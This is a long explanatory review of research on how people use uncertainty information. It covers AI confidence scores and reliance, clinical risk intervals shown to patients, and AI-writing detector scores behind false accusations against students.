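People lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI when its confidence scores were ten points too high or too low. Scores that were too high led them to accept more wrong answers, and scores that were too low led them to reject more right answers. Without a warning, most people thought the scores were about right. Only 12 of the 42 people shown scores that were too low recognised the error, as did 11 of the 42 shown scores that were too high.

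These results also show why reported trust is a poor measure of reliance. The three groups without a warning rated their trust in the AI's answers between 5.0 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference, yet one group switched to those answers far more often than another.

With the warning, about three quarters of the people with misleading scores recognised the problem, but their answers hardly improved. Ideally, they would have subtracted ten points from exaggerated scores or added ten to understated ones. Instead, people with exaggerated scores rejected the AI's answers so often that they lost about as much as they gained, and both groups trusted its answers less, although its accuracy had not changed. The warning's wording may partly explain this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as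 large as the real one.

Some caution is needed about the middle row because the design ensured only that the scores matched the AI's accuracy on average, not that answers marked 80% were right more often than answers marked 60%. It therefore tested the general level of the scores, and scores that separated right answers from wrong ones might have helped more.

The photo task may also have suited confidence scores better than the census task did. People working alone on these photos averaged 65.1%. If the volunteers started near that level, those with accurate scores improved to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. They could outperform the AI only because they and the AI tended to misjudge different photos, which is when Zhang and colleagues expected a score to be useful.

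A developer might deliberately show wrong scores. If people reject too many good answers, slightly exaggerated scores would make them follow the model more, and some researchers have proposed adjusting scores for such reasons. Li and colleagues warn that the same technique could steer people into choices that harm them. Vendors also have a motive to exaggerate because they want their products used. Cagan suspected this motive in firms that overstated the precision of their house valuations.

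### When people's own confidence moves towards the AI's

Whether people follow an AI depends partly on how confident they are in their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, gave their own answer, and then saw the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when the two conflicted. Their accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answers but reached only 49.8%, which means many participants must have kept wrong answers they should have given up.

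To divide work well between a person and an AI, both the person's confidence and the AI's therefore need to be accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that the two are not independent. In their experiment, 270 paid participants each made 120 income predictions from the same kind of census data that Zhang and colleagues used. They made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone. Each time, they stated how sure they were of their own answer on a scale from 51 to 100%. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

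The researchers measured how far each participant's average confidence was from 80.4%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people worked with the AI. In the last 40 predictions, which people made without the AI, the gap widened slightly but was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's to a similar degree whether they took its advice and made the final decision, formed a team in which the more confident member's answer counted, or only watched the AI decide.

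Telling people after every question whether they had been right weakened the effect. Among those who got this feedback, the gap in the last stage was no longer significantly different from the gap in the first, while among the others it stayed almost the same as it had been with the AI. Many real decisions also lack this feedback. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

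The drift is harmful when the person is less accurate than the AI. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change as their confidence did. If someone with that accuracy drifts from 72% to 78% confidence, they go from eight points too confident to fourteen. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. The drift was an improvement for people who started out more confident than the AI.

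Before working with the AI, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. Afterwards, the correlation was close to zero. Participants with poorly calibrated confidence also made less accurate final decisions with the AI. When the more confident answer counted automatically, the correlation between poor calibration and final accuracy was −0.43.

The evidence for the drift has a serious gap: every group saw the AI's confidence, so nobody knows how people's confidence would have changed over 120 questions without it. Li and colleagues point out that some participants became less sure of themselves and others more sure, which rules out a general boost from having a helper. But people might also move towards the middle of the scale as they get used to a task. A comparison group that saw the AI's answers without its scores would help to settle this. The last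 stage came straight after the second, in a session of about half an hour. The effect therefore lasted for at least 40 questions, but how it would develop over months of daily use is unknown.

The people who worked with the AI as an adviser also rated their confidence in the final decision. On average, this rating was within 3.0 points of the AI's confidence score, compared with 7.9 points for their confidence in their own first answers. A doctor who has consulted such a system may therefore answer "how sure are you?" with something close to the AI's score, and the person asking may mistake it for a second opinion.

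### Predicted prices and the reason for the doubt

A display for a predicted price or rent has to show a spread of possible values. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four also saw a curve of likely rents, which was narrow (a standard deviation of $80), wide ($250), lopsided or two-peaked.

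People who saw a curve ended up closer to the model's prediction than people who didn't, whatever the curve's shape. This was true even for the double-humped curve, where the predicted rent lay in the dip between the humps and was among the less likely values. McGrath and colleagues concluded that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model, which would be worrying if the aim is to make them more careful.

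The evidence for this is thin. The differences between groups could have arisen by chance with a probability of 0.07. The researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent when they awarded a $30 bonus to the three most accurate participants, so the experiment rewarded agreement with the model and could not test accuracy. Each participant also saw the same kind of curve for every apartment, so those who saw only wide curves could not tell that the model was less sure than usual.

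Later experiments varied the uncertainty from one home to the next and got the opposite result. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, had paid volunteers estimate American house prices, see a price range from a simulated AI, and revise their estimates. The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

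Here the AI's estimate is the middle of its range. A person who first estimates $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and revises this to $360,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.6, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

In the first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, and the AI gave ranges extending from 3% to 90% either side of its prediction. People gave less weight to wider ranges, which was sensible because the researchers had made the AI's errors grow in proportion to the width. But people also changed their estimates much less if their first estimate already lay inside the range, which is more likely when the range is wide. An owner who believes a home is worth $420,000 may therefore feel confirmed by a range of $300,000 to $500,000, even though that range would fit almost anything the owner might have believed.

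Holstein and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the reason for the uncertainty matters. They told half of the participants that it was aleatoric, which they called "data uncertainty", and the other half that it was epistemic, or "knowledge uncertainty". Reliance fell about 50% more steeply with the epistemic label, as though people minded ignorance more than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

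The second experiment, with 80 new people and 16 homes each, showed everyone a range and also showed half of them a separate grade for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The grades made no significant difference to average reliance (a weight of 0.45 with grades and 0.48 without). Among people who saw the grades, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both were lowest to 0.18 when both were highest, where people ignored the advice completely in at least half of the answers. People reacted to the two kinds of uncertainty in much the same way. If anything, they were now more sensitive to the aleatoric kind, so the trend in the first experiment was probably chance. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected advice outright more often when they could see that one kind of uncertainty was high.

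The finding is more convincing because every participant had taken a tutorial on the two kinds of uncertainty and passed a test on it. They could tell uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance, but they did not act on the difference, even though the two can call for different next steps. A display would probably have to state the next step as well as the kind of uncertainty. The experiments did not measure whether any of this made the estimates more accurate, and none of the participants owned the homes.

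### Numbers, words and pictures

The experiments used different displays but seldom compared them. Zhang and colleagues wrote "times out of 10" because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they didn't test this format against percentages. Li and colleagues put a coloured bar beside their percentages in the photo task, so it's unclear whether people followed the bar or the percentage. None of these experiments showed some people a traffic light and others a number for the same prediction.

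Marusich and colleagues made the most careful comparison, in a second experiment with 600 people. They showed the uncertainty as either a single value or a spread of values, drawn as either a needle on a dial or a group of dots. None of the four combinations was better than the others. Both comparisons had 300 people on each side, so the study would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The choice among these displays therefore seems to matter little.

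McGrath and colleagues review games about weather and buses which suggest that showing more detail about uncertainty is not always better. Players running an imaginary farm did best with a display simpler than the full distribution. Players deciding when to salt icy roads earned more when they saw error bars around a snow forecast, but explicit probabilities did not increase their earnings further. Players trying to catch a bus got the most consistent results with a display of dots.

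The kind of uncertainty shown can matter more than how it is shown. Holstein and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that were likely to be wrong made programmers more efficient, but highlighting the parts where the AI's own probabilities were low did not.

Verbal grades can also be hard to interpret. Holstein and colleagues chose them because they demand less effort and help people who are uncomfortable with numbers, but they acknowledge that "high" means different things to different people. Their grades also ranked each kind of uncertainty only against other homes, with a quarter of the homes in each grade. Under that rule, an excellent model and a terrible one would both grade a quarter of their estimates "very high" for uncertainty. An owner would need to know the rule to understand what the grade meant.

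Seeing uncertainty may also move people from quick rules of thumb to more analytical reasoning, according to qualitative evidence from Prabhudesai and co-authors (2023) that Holstein and colleagues cite. Marusich and colleagues are more skeptical of such research because it relies on subjective assessments and uses uncertainty figures that have not been properly calibrated.

It is hard to tell from these samples how much any of this depends on numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities. Of the 95 people who estimated rents in Cambridge, 64 described their understanding of probability as strong and 30 as moderate, leaving one with little or none. Holstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the test on uncertainty twice. That was reasonable for an experiment about two technical concepts, but patients and borrowers see scores without having to pass a test first.

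## Risk estimates given to patients

Patients who receive a risk estimate are reading about themselves, unlike the volunteers who guessed strangers' incomes. The estimate may affect whether they take a drug for years or have an operation. It usually comes from a clinical prediction model, which uses facts about a patient to calculate the probability of a medical event. Some of these models also produce an interval around the probability, and researchers disagree about whether patients should see the interval.

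### How a model arrives at one patient's risk

Many clinical models use logistic regression. The software adds up points for the patient's characteristics and converts the total, *s*, into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Suppose a model estimates a person's risk of a heart attack within ten years. It starts everyone at −3.0, adds 0.8 for each decade of age above 50, and adds 1.7 for a rare inherited condition. A 60-year-old without the condition has a total of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. With the condition, the total is −0.5 and the risk is 38%.

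Developers estimate the points from past patients, and a different group of patients would have given somewhat different points. Riley and colleagues describe bootstrapping, a general way to find out how much this matters. The developer draws a new sample at random from the original patients, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and fits the model again. After a thousand rounds, the developer has a thousand slightly different risk estimates for the new patient, and the middle 95% of them form the interval.

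Riley and colleagues examined how stable individual risk estimates were in two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one trained on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model trained on 500 patients was far less stable. It gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

Few patients or doctors see such an interval, but CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury, shows one. For an imaginary 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, gives only a single figure.

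### Counting similar patients

Thomassen and colleagues express the same uncertainty as an effective sample size, the number of similar patients on which one person's prediction effectively rests. For a risk *p* and an effective sample size *n*, the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a risk of 10% and an effective sample size of 50, the square root is about 0.042. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2% to 18%. With 2,000 patients the margin is 1.3 points and the interval runs from about 9% to 11%. Forty times as many patients make the interval only about six times narrower. (The formula is crude for small groups. A better approximation for 50 patients gives 4% to 21%.)

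The same arithmetic can convert an interval into a number of patients. The CRASH interval is about as wide as it would be if doctors had observed 80 patients just like the 54-year-old, and the interval from 8% to 58% corresponds to about 11 patients.

Even studies much larger than the one with 28 patients in shock leave some people poorly represented. Thomassen and colleagues fitted two published models to data from 23,034 American heart attack patients. Five patients had an effective sample size below 30 under the model with 7 predictors, and sixteen did under the model with 15. Most clinical models are fitted to data from far fewer people. Patients with unusual characteristics have the most to gain from a personal estimate, because the average is of little use to them, but their estimates are usually the least certain. Riley and colleagues cite a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy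 that gave more uncertain predictions for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

A bigger effective sample size is not always better, because a developer could increase it by leaving out whatever makes a patient unusual. Thomassen and colleagues found that adding shock to a model that used only age sharply reduced the effective sample size for patients who had arrived at hospital in shock. But shock strongly predicts death, so leaving it out would have given those patients a more certain but less useful risk estimate.

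### What the interval leaves open

An interval of 9% to 11% around a patient's risk of a heart attack is an estimate of the rate of heart attacks among people with the same recorded characteristics. If the model has the right form and researchers repeated the whole study many times with new patients, about 95% of their intervals would contain that rate. An owner can check after a sale whether a price range contained the price, but one patient's outcome can't show that a risk interval was wrong, because the patient either has a heart attack or doesn't, and the interval is for a rate.

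More data can narrow the range of a risk estimate from 2–18% to 9–11%, but even a patient whose risk is known to be exactly 10% cannot know whether the event will happen to them. This remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it is by far the larger part of the patient's uncertainty about their own outcome.

The interval can also be too narrow, because it leaves out the developer's other choices, which had a large effect in the ovarian cancer study. Barreñada and colleagues also counted how often their models disagreed about whether a woman's risk was above 10%, a common threshold for treatment decisions. When the models differed only in their random sample of 10,000 patients, an average of 1% disagreed with the majority about a given woman. When they also differed in statistical method, measurements and hospital, 11% did. With samples of 400 patients, the two figures were 6% and 12%,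 so the larger samples did little to reduce the second.

Riley and colleagues describe a model of breast cancer recurrence that researchers tested on new patients. Among women with an estimated risk of 20%, the actual recurrence rate was probably between 25% and 45%. An interval from 18% to 22% would have looked reassuringly precise to those women but been wrong.

### Experiments with ranges

Much of the early research on how people react to risks given as ranges used colon cancer as its example. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes focus groups with 48 American adults. Most of them worried more about a risk "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than about a risk of 9%, although some worried less about the range and others were indifferent. Psychologists call this dislike of imprecise probabilities ambiguity aversion.

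*Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) reports two web experiments in which adults aged 40 and over received hypothetical "individual" risks of colorectal cancer. In the first experiment, with 240 people, some saw a single figure and others a range, either in text or on a bar graph. Ranges increased worry overall, but while they raised both worry and perceived risk in text, they lowered both on the graph. Less optimistic people reacted more strongly. In the second experiment, with 135 people and fuller displays, text and graphs had similar effects.

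Giving a range also made people less influenced by how the risk compared with other people's. This could be good, because someone whose risk is uncertain shouldn't make too much of being slightly above average, but it could also lead them to ignore a comparison that would have helped them.

These results are weaker evidence about a display like CRASH's than they seem. The experiments replaced a single figure with a range, whereas calculators usually show both. People who saw the range did not see the 9%, so they may have focused on the 13%. The participants also were not making decisions about their own health.

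In a later experiment, Han, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to convey the randomness that remains even when a risk is known exactly (*Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates*). Displays that represented randomness made people feel less certain about the risk, and a moving display had the largest effect. The differences between displays were significant only among people with low optimism. Feeling less certain is arguably the right response to randomness, which is a reason not to treat every increase in unease as harm.

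Most research on people who receive their own risk has addressed other questions. *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models* compared two ways of estimating breast cancer risk. The share of participants with an accurate idea of their risk group rose from 47% before the assessment to 65% afterwards. People in the high-risk group were more distressed, scoring 9.3 on a distress scale, compared with 3.7 for moderate risk and 3.0 for average risk. So real patients react to how high the number is, but the study did not test whether an interval would have added to their distress.

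### Whether people understand a margin of error

Causing worry would be easier to justify if people understood the range. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested whether they do in parallel randomised trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 people in the final analysis. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some summaries included a margin of error, and some explained in plain language how sure the researchers were.

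In the test of the margin of error, participants chose which of four statements best matched the information. Depending on the wording of the rest of the summary, 21% to 36% of people who saw the margin chose correctly, compared with 0% to 4% of those who didn't. The margin clearly changed what people thought, but random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so most readers evidently did not understand it.

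Plain language worked somewhat better. In the American trial, 37% of readers understood how uncertain the benefit was when the summary described the uncertainty in ordinary words, compared with 21% when it did not. In Norway the figures were 53% and 42%. The summaries covered the average effect of a treatment, which is a simpler idea than an interval around one's own probability of disease. Patients might pay closer attention to a number about themselves, but there is no obvious reason they would find it easier to understand.

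### Trust in the number and in its source

Doctors may also fear that they will lose their patients' trust if they admit uncertainty. The largest experiments on this used news statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which a total of 4,249 people read figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

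Across the four experiments, showing a range beside the number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly changed trust in the people who produced it. A sentence saying the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. The larger drop is partly reasonable, because that wording could mean almost anything, whereas the range for unemployment extended only about 5% either way. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because people did not recognize it as a sign of uncertainty.

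The researchers then ran a test on the live *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

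In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues reported that halving or doubling the width of the range around a figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that people had nothing to compare the width with. If patients react in the same way, they will treat 9–11% and 2–18% alike unless someone tells them that the first is unusually precise and the second is not. The small effects on trust may also not carry over to a consultation, because a patient has more at stake than someone reading about unemployment.

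### Wording for people without training

Thomassen and colleagues suggest replacing the interval with a sentence such as "this number is effectively based on 55 patients like you". This is easy to follow and makes the difference between 50 and 2,000 patients clear, but they have not tested it on patients. The sentence would also be false for some people with very low or very high risks, because their effective sample sizes can exceed the number of people in the study. In a study of 1,214 people, some young heart attack patients had an effective sample size above 1,214.

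OPIS, a public website that patients already use, shows what they find confusing. It estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF, using a model trained on data from 113,873 women. A typical result is "35.04%", with the explanation that about 35 of 100 couples would have a baby after one cycle. The site gives no interval, and the two decimal places suggest a precision that no study could achieve. Justifying them would take about 350 million similar couples, by the formula above.

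In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) examined feedback from 37 patients and seven health professionals who used OPIS. About a quarter of the patients did not understand what their results meant. All seven professionals found the presentation user-friendly, so testing the tool only on them would not have revealed the problem. The sample is very small, and people who leave feedback may not be typical.

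The patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given some fact about themselves that the form did not cover. They had good reason to ask, because the model was trained on British treatments between 1999 and 2008 and leaves out weight and smoking, both of which affect fertility. These patients would probably benefit from a sentence listing the omitted factors and whether each usually raises or lowers the chance of success, since a confidence interval would not answer their question.

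Sivaprasad and Reiter planned to test written explanations on users. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) includes a survey that asks people to read the prediction tool's result for a fictional patient and state her chance of success after one cycle. This tests their understanding better than asking whether they liked the page, although the result isn't their own.

Other advice on wording is fairly consistent. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, recommend adding numbers to words such as "common", and giving both the chance that an outcome will happen and the chance that it won't. In a study of personal COVID-19 risks, participants thought a result was more uncertain when they read that 2% of people like them would die than when they read that 98% would survive. *Navigating the Prescription Drug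 Information System* (July 2026) also recommends pairing words with numerical ranges, and showing patients where evidence is missing, for example with an empty cell in a table.

### Whether patients should see the interval

One argument for disclosure is that patients want it. Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. The member of the Ewing sarcoma group who had wondered about the "70% chance of survival" called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that predictions are uncertain. People who join such groups may want more information than most patients do, but there is some wider evidence. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, 111 people in Britain watched two videos about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. An estimated 64% preferred the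 one that expressed more uncertainty about the diagnosis, even though it worried them more. However, two thirds of the participants were over 50, three quarters had degrees, and the videos contained no risk models.

Opponents of disclosure reply that a probability already expresses uncertainty, and that adding a second layer may only confuse people. Riley and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Kattan as one such opponent. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which issues guidance on materials that help patients choose treatments, advises caution because uncertainty about a risk estimate may be distressing and hard to understand. Thomassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which showing patients intervals around their estimates had little effect on how they saw their risk but increased their worry.

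There is also a good mathematical argument that the interval often shouldn't change a decision. Suppose a patient has an estimated risk of 10%, would take a drug if their risk were above 5%, and has to decide today. They should take it whether the interval is 9–11% or 2–18%, because the expected harm of not taking it depends only on the average risk, which is 10% either way.

The argument fails when the patient can wait or have another test. If plausible values are normally distributed around 10%, the chance that the true rate is below 5% is about 12% for the patient with the wide interval and practically zero for the patient with the narrow one. More information could therefore change the first patient's decision but not the second's. Patients may also want to understand their situation even if it wouldn't change their choice of treatment. Schneider and colleagues distinguish informing people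 from persuading them, and argue that informing should be judged by what people understand, not what they do.

Accounting for uncertainty can also change the estimate itself. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The usual formula puts his risk at 5.1%. Averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which suggests no biopsy. His doctor could use this better figure without showing him an interval.

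A third group of proposals would withhold or improve doubtful estimates. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that, as a start, a model could make no prediction for a patient whose effective sample size is below 10. This rule is lenient, because a 10% risk based on 10 patients has an interval from about 2% to 40%. A stricter rule would leave more patients with unusual characteristics without an estimate, and doctors find these patients the hardest to judge from experience. Improving the model may do more good. Pate and colleagues calculated that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model, mostly through failure to account for the fall in heart disease. A conventional interval would not have shown any of them this error.

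The two main sides disagree less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues want every model to calculate its uncertainty so that doctors and regulators can see it, but they do not recommend showing it to patients by default. That seems right on present evidence, provided patients know they can ask for it. However, it leaves a lot to the doctor's judgement, and *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians’ communication of uncertainty* found plenty of advice to adapt the message to the patient but few practical suggestions for doing so. None of the experiments described here gave patients their own risk estimates, with an interval for only some of them, and then tracked what they chose.

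Riley and colleagues show why a single rule would be difficult. Two men each have an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. One is 85 with several other illnesses, and may reasonably decide that even a 10% risk is too low to justify a biopsy. The other is 40 and healthy, and might want another test before he decides.

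## AI-writing scores and accused students

A student whose essay goes through an AI-writing detector didn't ask for the result, and the university decides what to do with it, whereas a patient can use a risk estimate to choose a treatment. These detectors are classifiers that estimate whether a chatbot or similar tool produced a text. Turnitin, an American company whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added a detector in 2023.

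### What the percentage counts

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the main number in the report as the percentage of "qualifying text" that the model classifies as likely AI-generated. Qualifying text means prose sentences in paragraphs, and a submission needs at least 300 words of it. If an essay has 50 sentences of equal length and the model flags 42 of them, the score is 84%. That score doesn't show whether it is more likely that a chatbot wrote most of the essay or that the student wrote every word in a style the model misclassifies as AI-generated.

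A Turnitin score of 84% is an estimate of how much of the text AI generated, not the chance that the student cheated. If a student writes half an essay and a chatbot writes the other half, the correct score is 50%, even if everyone knows which half the chatbot wrote. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that the student used AI at some point or the fraction of the text that looks AI-like. Some universities have encouraged people to read the score as a probability. *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a guide from the University of Wisconsin–Superior, tells instructors that a higher score makes it "more likely" that AI generated or manipulated the submission. This is partly true, because Turnitin finds more false positives (human-written text that the model flags as AI) at low scores.

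The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* makes a different mistake. It explains that the tool flags text only when the combined scores of its sentences reach a 98% confidence threshold, then tells students that if the tool reports 40% of a text as AI-generated, "it is 98% confident that is the case". The 98% is the model's own confidence, which does not automatically match how often it is right. The university added that it was running its own tests and seeking more detail on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of AI-written and human-written text that it classifies correctly.

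Even a correct flag doesn't prove cheating, because some assignments allow AI. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, but only 10% were more than 80% AI-written.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, which is nine essays. Of the 89 students it flags, nine, or about 10%, are innocent.

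Now suppose that a chatbot wrote only 20 of the essays. At the same detection rate, the detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, or about ten. About 38% of the flagged students are innocent, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

In general, if *b* is the share of essays that are AI-written (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written essays that it wrongly flags,

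innocent share of flagged students = *f*(1 − *b*) / ( *f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b* )

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of flagged students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 9.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 200 | 160 | 8 | 5% |

Vendors publish *f*, the false positive rate. An accused student needs the figure in the last column, which a vendor can't calculate without knowing how many of the student's classmates used a chatbot.

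Turnitin's data suggest that the base rate of AI use has changed a lot. According to *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators*, a company release on Scoop, the share of English-language submissions with at least 80% AI writing rose from 3.3% in mid-2023 to 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. The rate also varies by country. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) puts the share of American submissions scoring above 80% at 19.4%, about twice the British and Australian rates. These figures come from the detector, so they include its mistakes and leave out whatever it missed. The 2023 figure also comes from the original tool and the later one from the latest version, so better detection may explain part of the rise. If the figures are roughly right, though, a flag is stronger evidence of AI use today than it was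 in 2023.

No single base rate is the right one for a particular student. A university could group her with all its students, with those in a nursing course where few people use chatbots, or with those who write their first drafts by hand. This is the reference class problem again, and the choice of group could decide whether she looks guilty.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations at a large university. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) cites a memo in which Washington State University explained why it cancelled its detector contract in February. The software had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them. That estimate is slightly too high, because the 1% applies only to human-written work. If AI had written 15% of the assignments, the number would be about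 1,275.

The risk also adds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 honest essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may get several flags while most students never get any.

### Withholding doubtful scores

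Turnitin doesn't show exact scores from 1 to 19%. The instructor sees an asterisk instead, and the report highlights no text. The company says it does this because its tests found more false positives in this range. Reports made before July 2024 may still show the number.

This protects some students, because an instructor has no highlighted passages to confront them with. But the instructor can still see from the asterisk that the model flagged something. The asterisk also makes scores of 20% or more look free of doubt. In an essay with 1,000 words of qualifying text, 190 flagged words produce an asterisk, while 200 produce an exact score and highlights. The rule depends on how much text the model flagged, which is only a rough guide to whether the flag is right.

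Turnitin has also changed how it presents the scores it does show. Since August 2025, instructors have had to accept a one-time disclaimer before scores appear in the list of submissions, according to Turnitin's release notes. In August 2026, Turnitin dropped the separate highlight colour for AI text that a paraphrasing tool had reworked, partly because instructors could take the colours to "imply more certainty" about which tool a student had used.

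These warnings are for staff, and whether the student sees the report depends on the instructor. According to Turnitin's current guide, instructors can make the report available to students, who then see the percentage, the highlights and guidance on the report's limitations. Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?* says that students can't see reports, but that an instructor can download one and share it. That page probably describes an older arrangement. Under either arrangement, an instructor can accuse a student before the student has seen the score.

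GPTZero, another detector, gives a text a label, such as "AI" or "mixed", and a level of confidence in that label. Unlike Turnitin's percentage, this separates how much of the text looks AI-written from the model's confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested these labels, and those of a third detector, Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag on them is a mistake.

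Both detectors had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the "AI" label. For GPTZero, accepting lower-confidence results raised the rate marginally, counting "mixed" essays as AI use raised it somewhat more, and doing both raised it about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" essays counted. Error rates were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submits several essays.

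An institution can therefore raise a cautious detector's false positive rate by the way it uses the labels. In the example of 1,000 essays with 100 written by AI, raising that rate from 1% to 10% would result in 90 innocent students being flagged. Even if the looser rule caught all 100 AI-written essays, nearly half of the flagged students would be innocent.

### Error rates for non-native writers

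Error rates can be very different for kinds of writing other than application essays. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. They used 135,389 manuscripts from a professional editing service, each paired with the version a native speaker had edited. False positive rates on human-written texts ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the detector.

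A false positive rate of 100% means the detector flagged every human-written text it was tested on, so its flags carry no information. A detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%, so that rate is not necessarily good. The rates vary so widely that "an AI detector flagged this" means very little without the detector's name and its record on similar writing.

Park and colleagues could isolate the effect of the editing because both versions of a document had the same author and content. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others. A student who pays for proofreading therefore can't predict whether it will make a false flag more or less likely. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, an editing company with an interest in how universities treat edited work.

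*Who Wrote This?* summarises earlier evidence of bias from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so the detectors flagged the essays less often after AI had altered them. The bias probably arises because detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use more common words and more regular sentences.

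People still cite these figures. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), a post by the founder of an education technology company, opens with them, but *Who Wrote This?* cautions that they may not apply to current systems. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector vendor Turnitin responded to the study by reporting that its own false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. The same paper notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI. An average error rate would be equally uninformative for these students.

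### The Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes the cases of two students at the Australian Catholic University (ACU). Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student, was on her final placement when the university emailed to accuse her of using AI on an assignment and asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. The university took six months to clear her, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she wasn't offered a graduate position.

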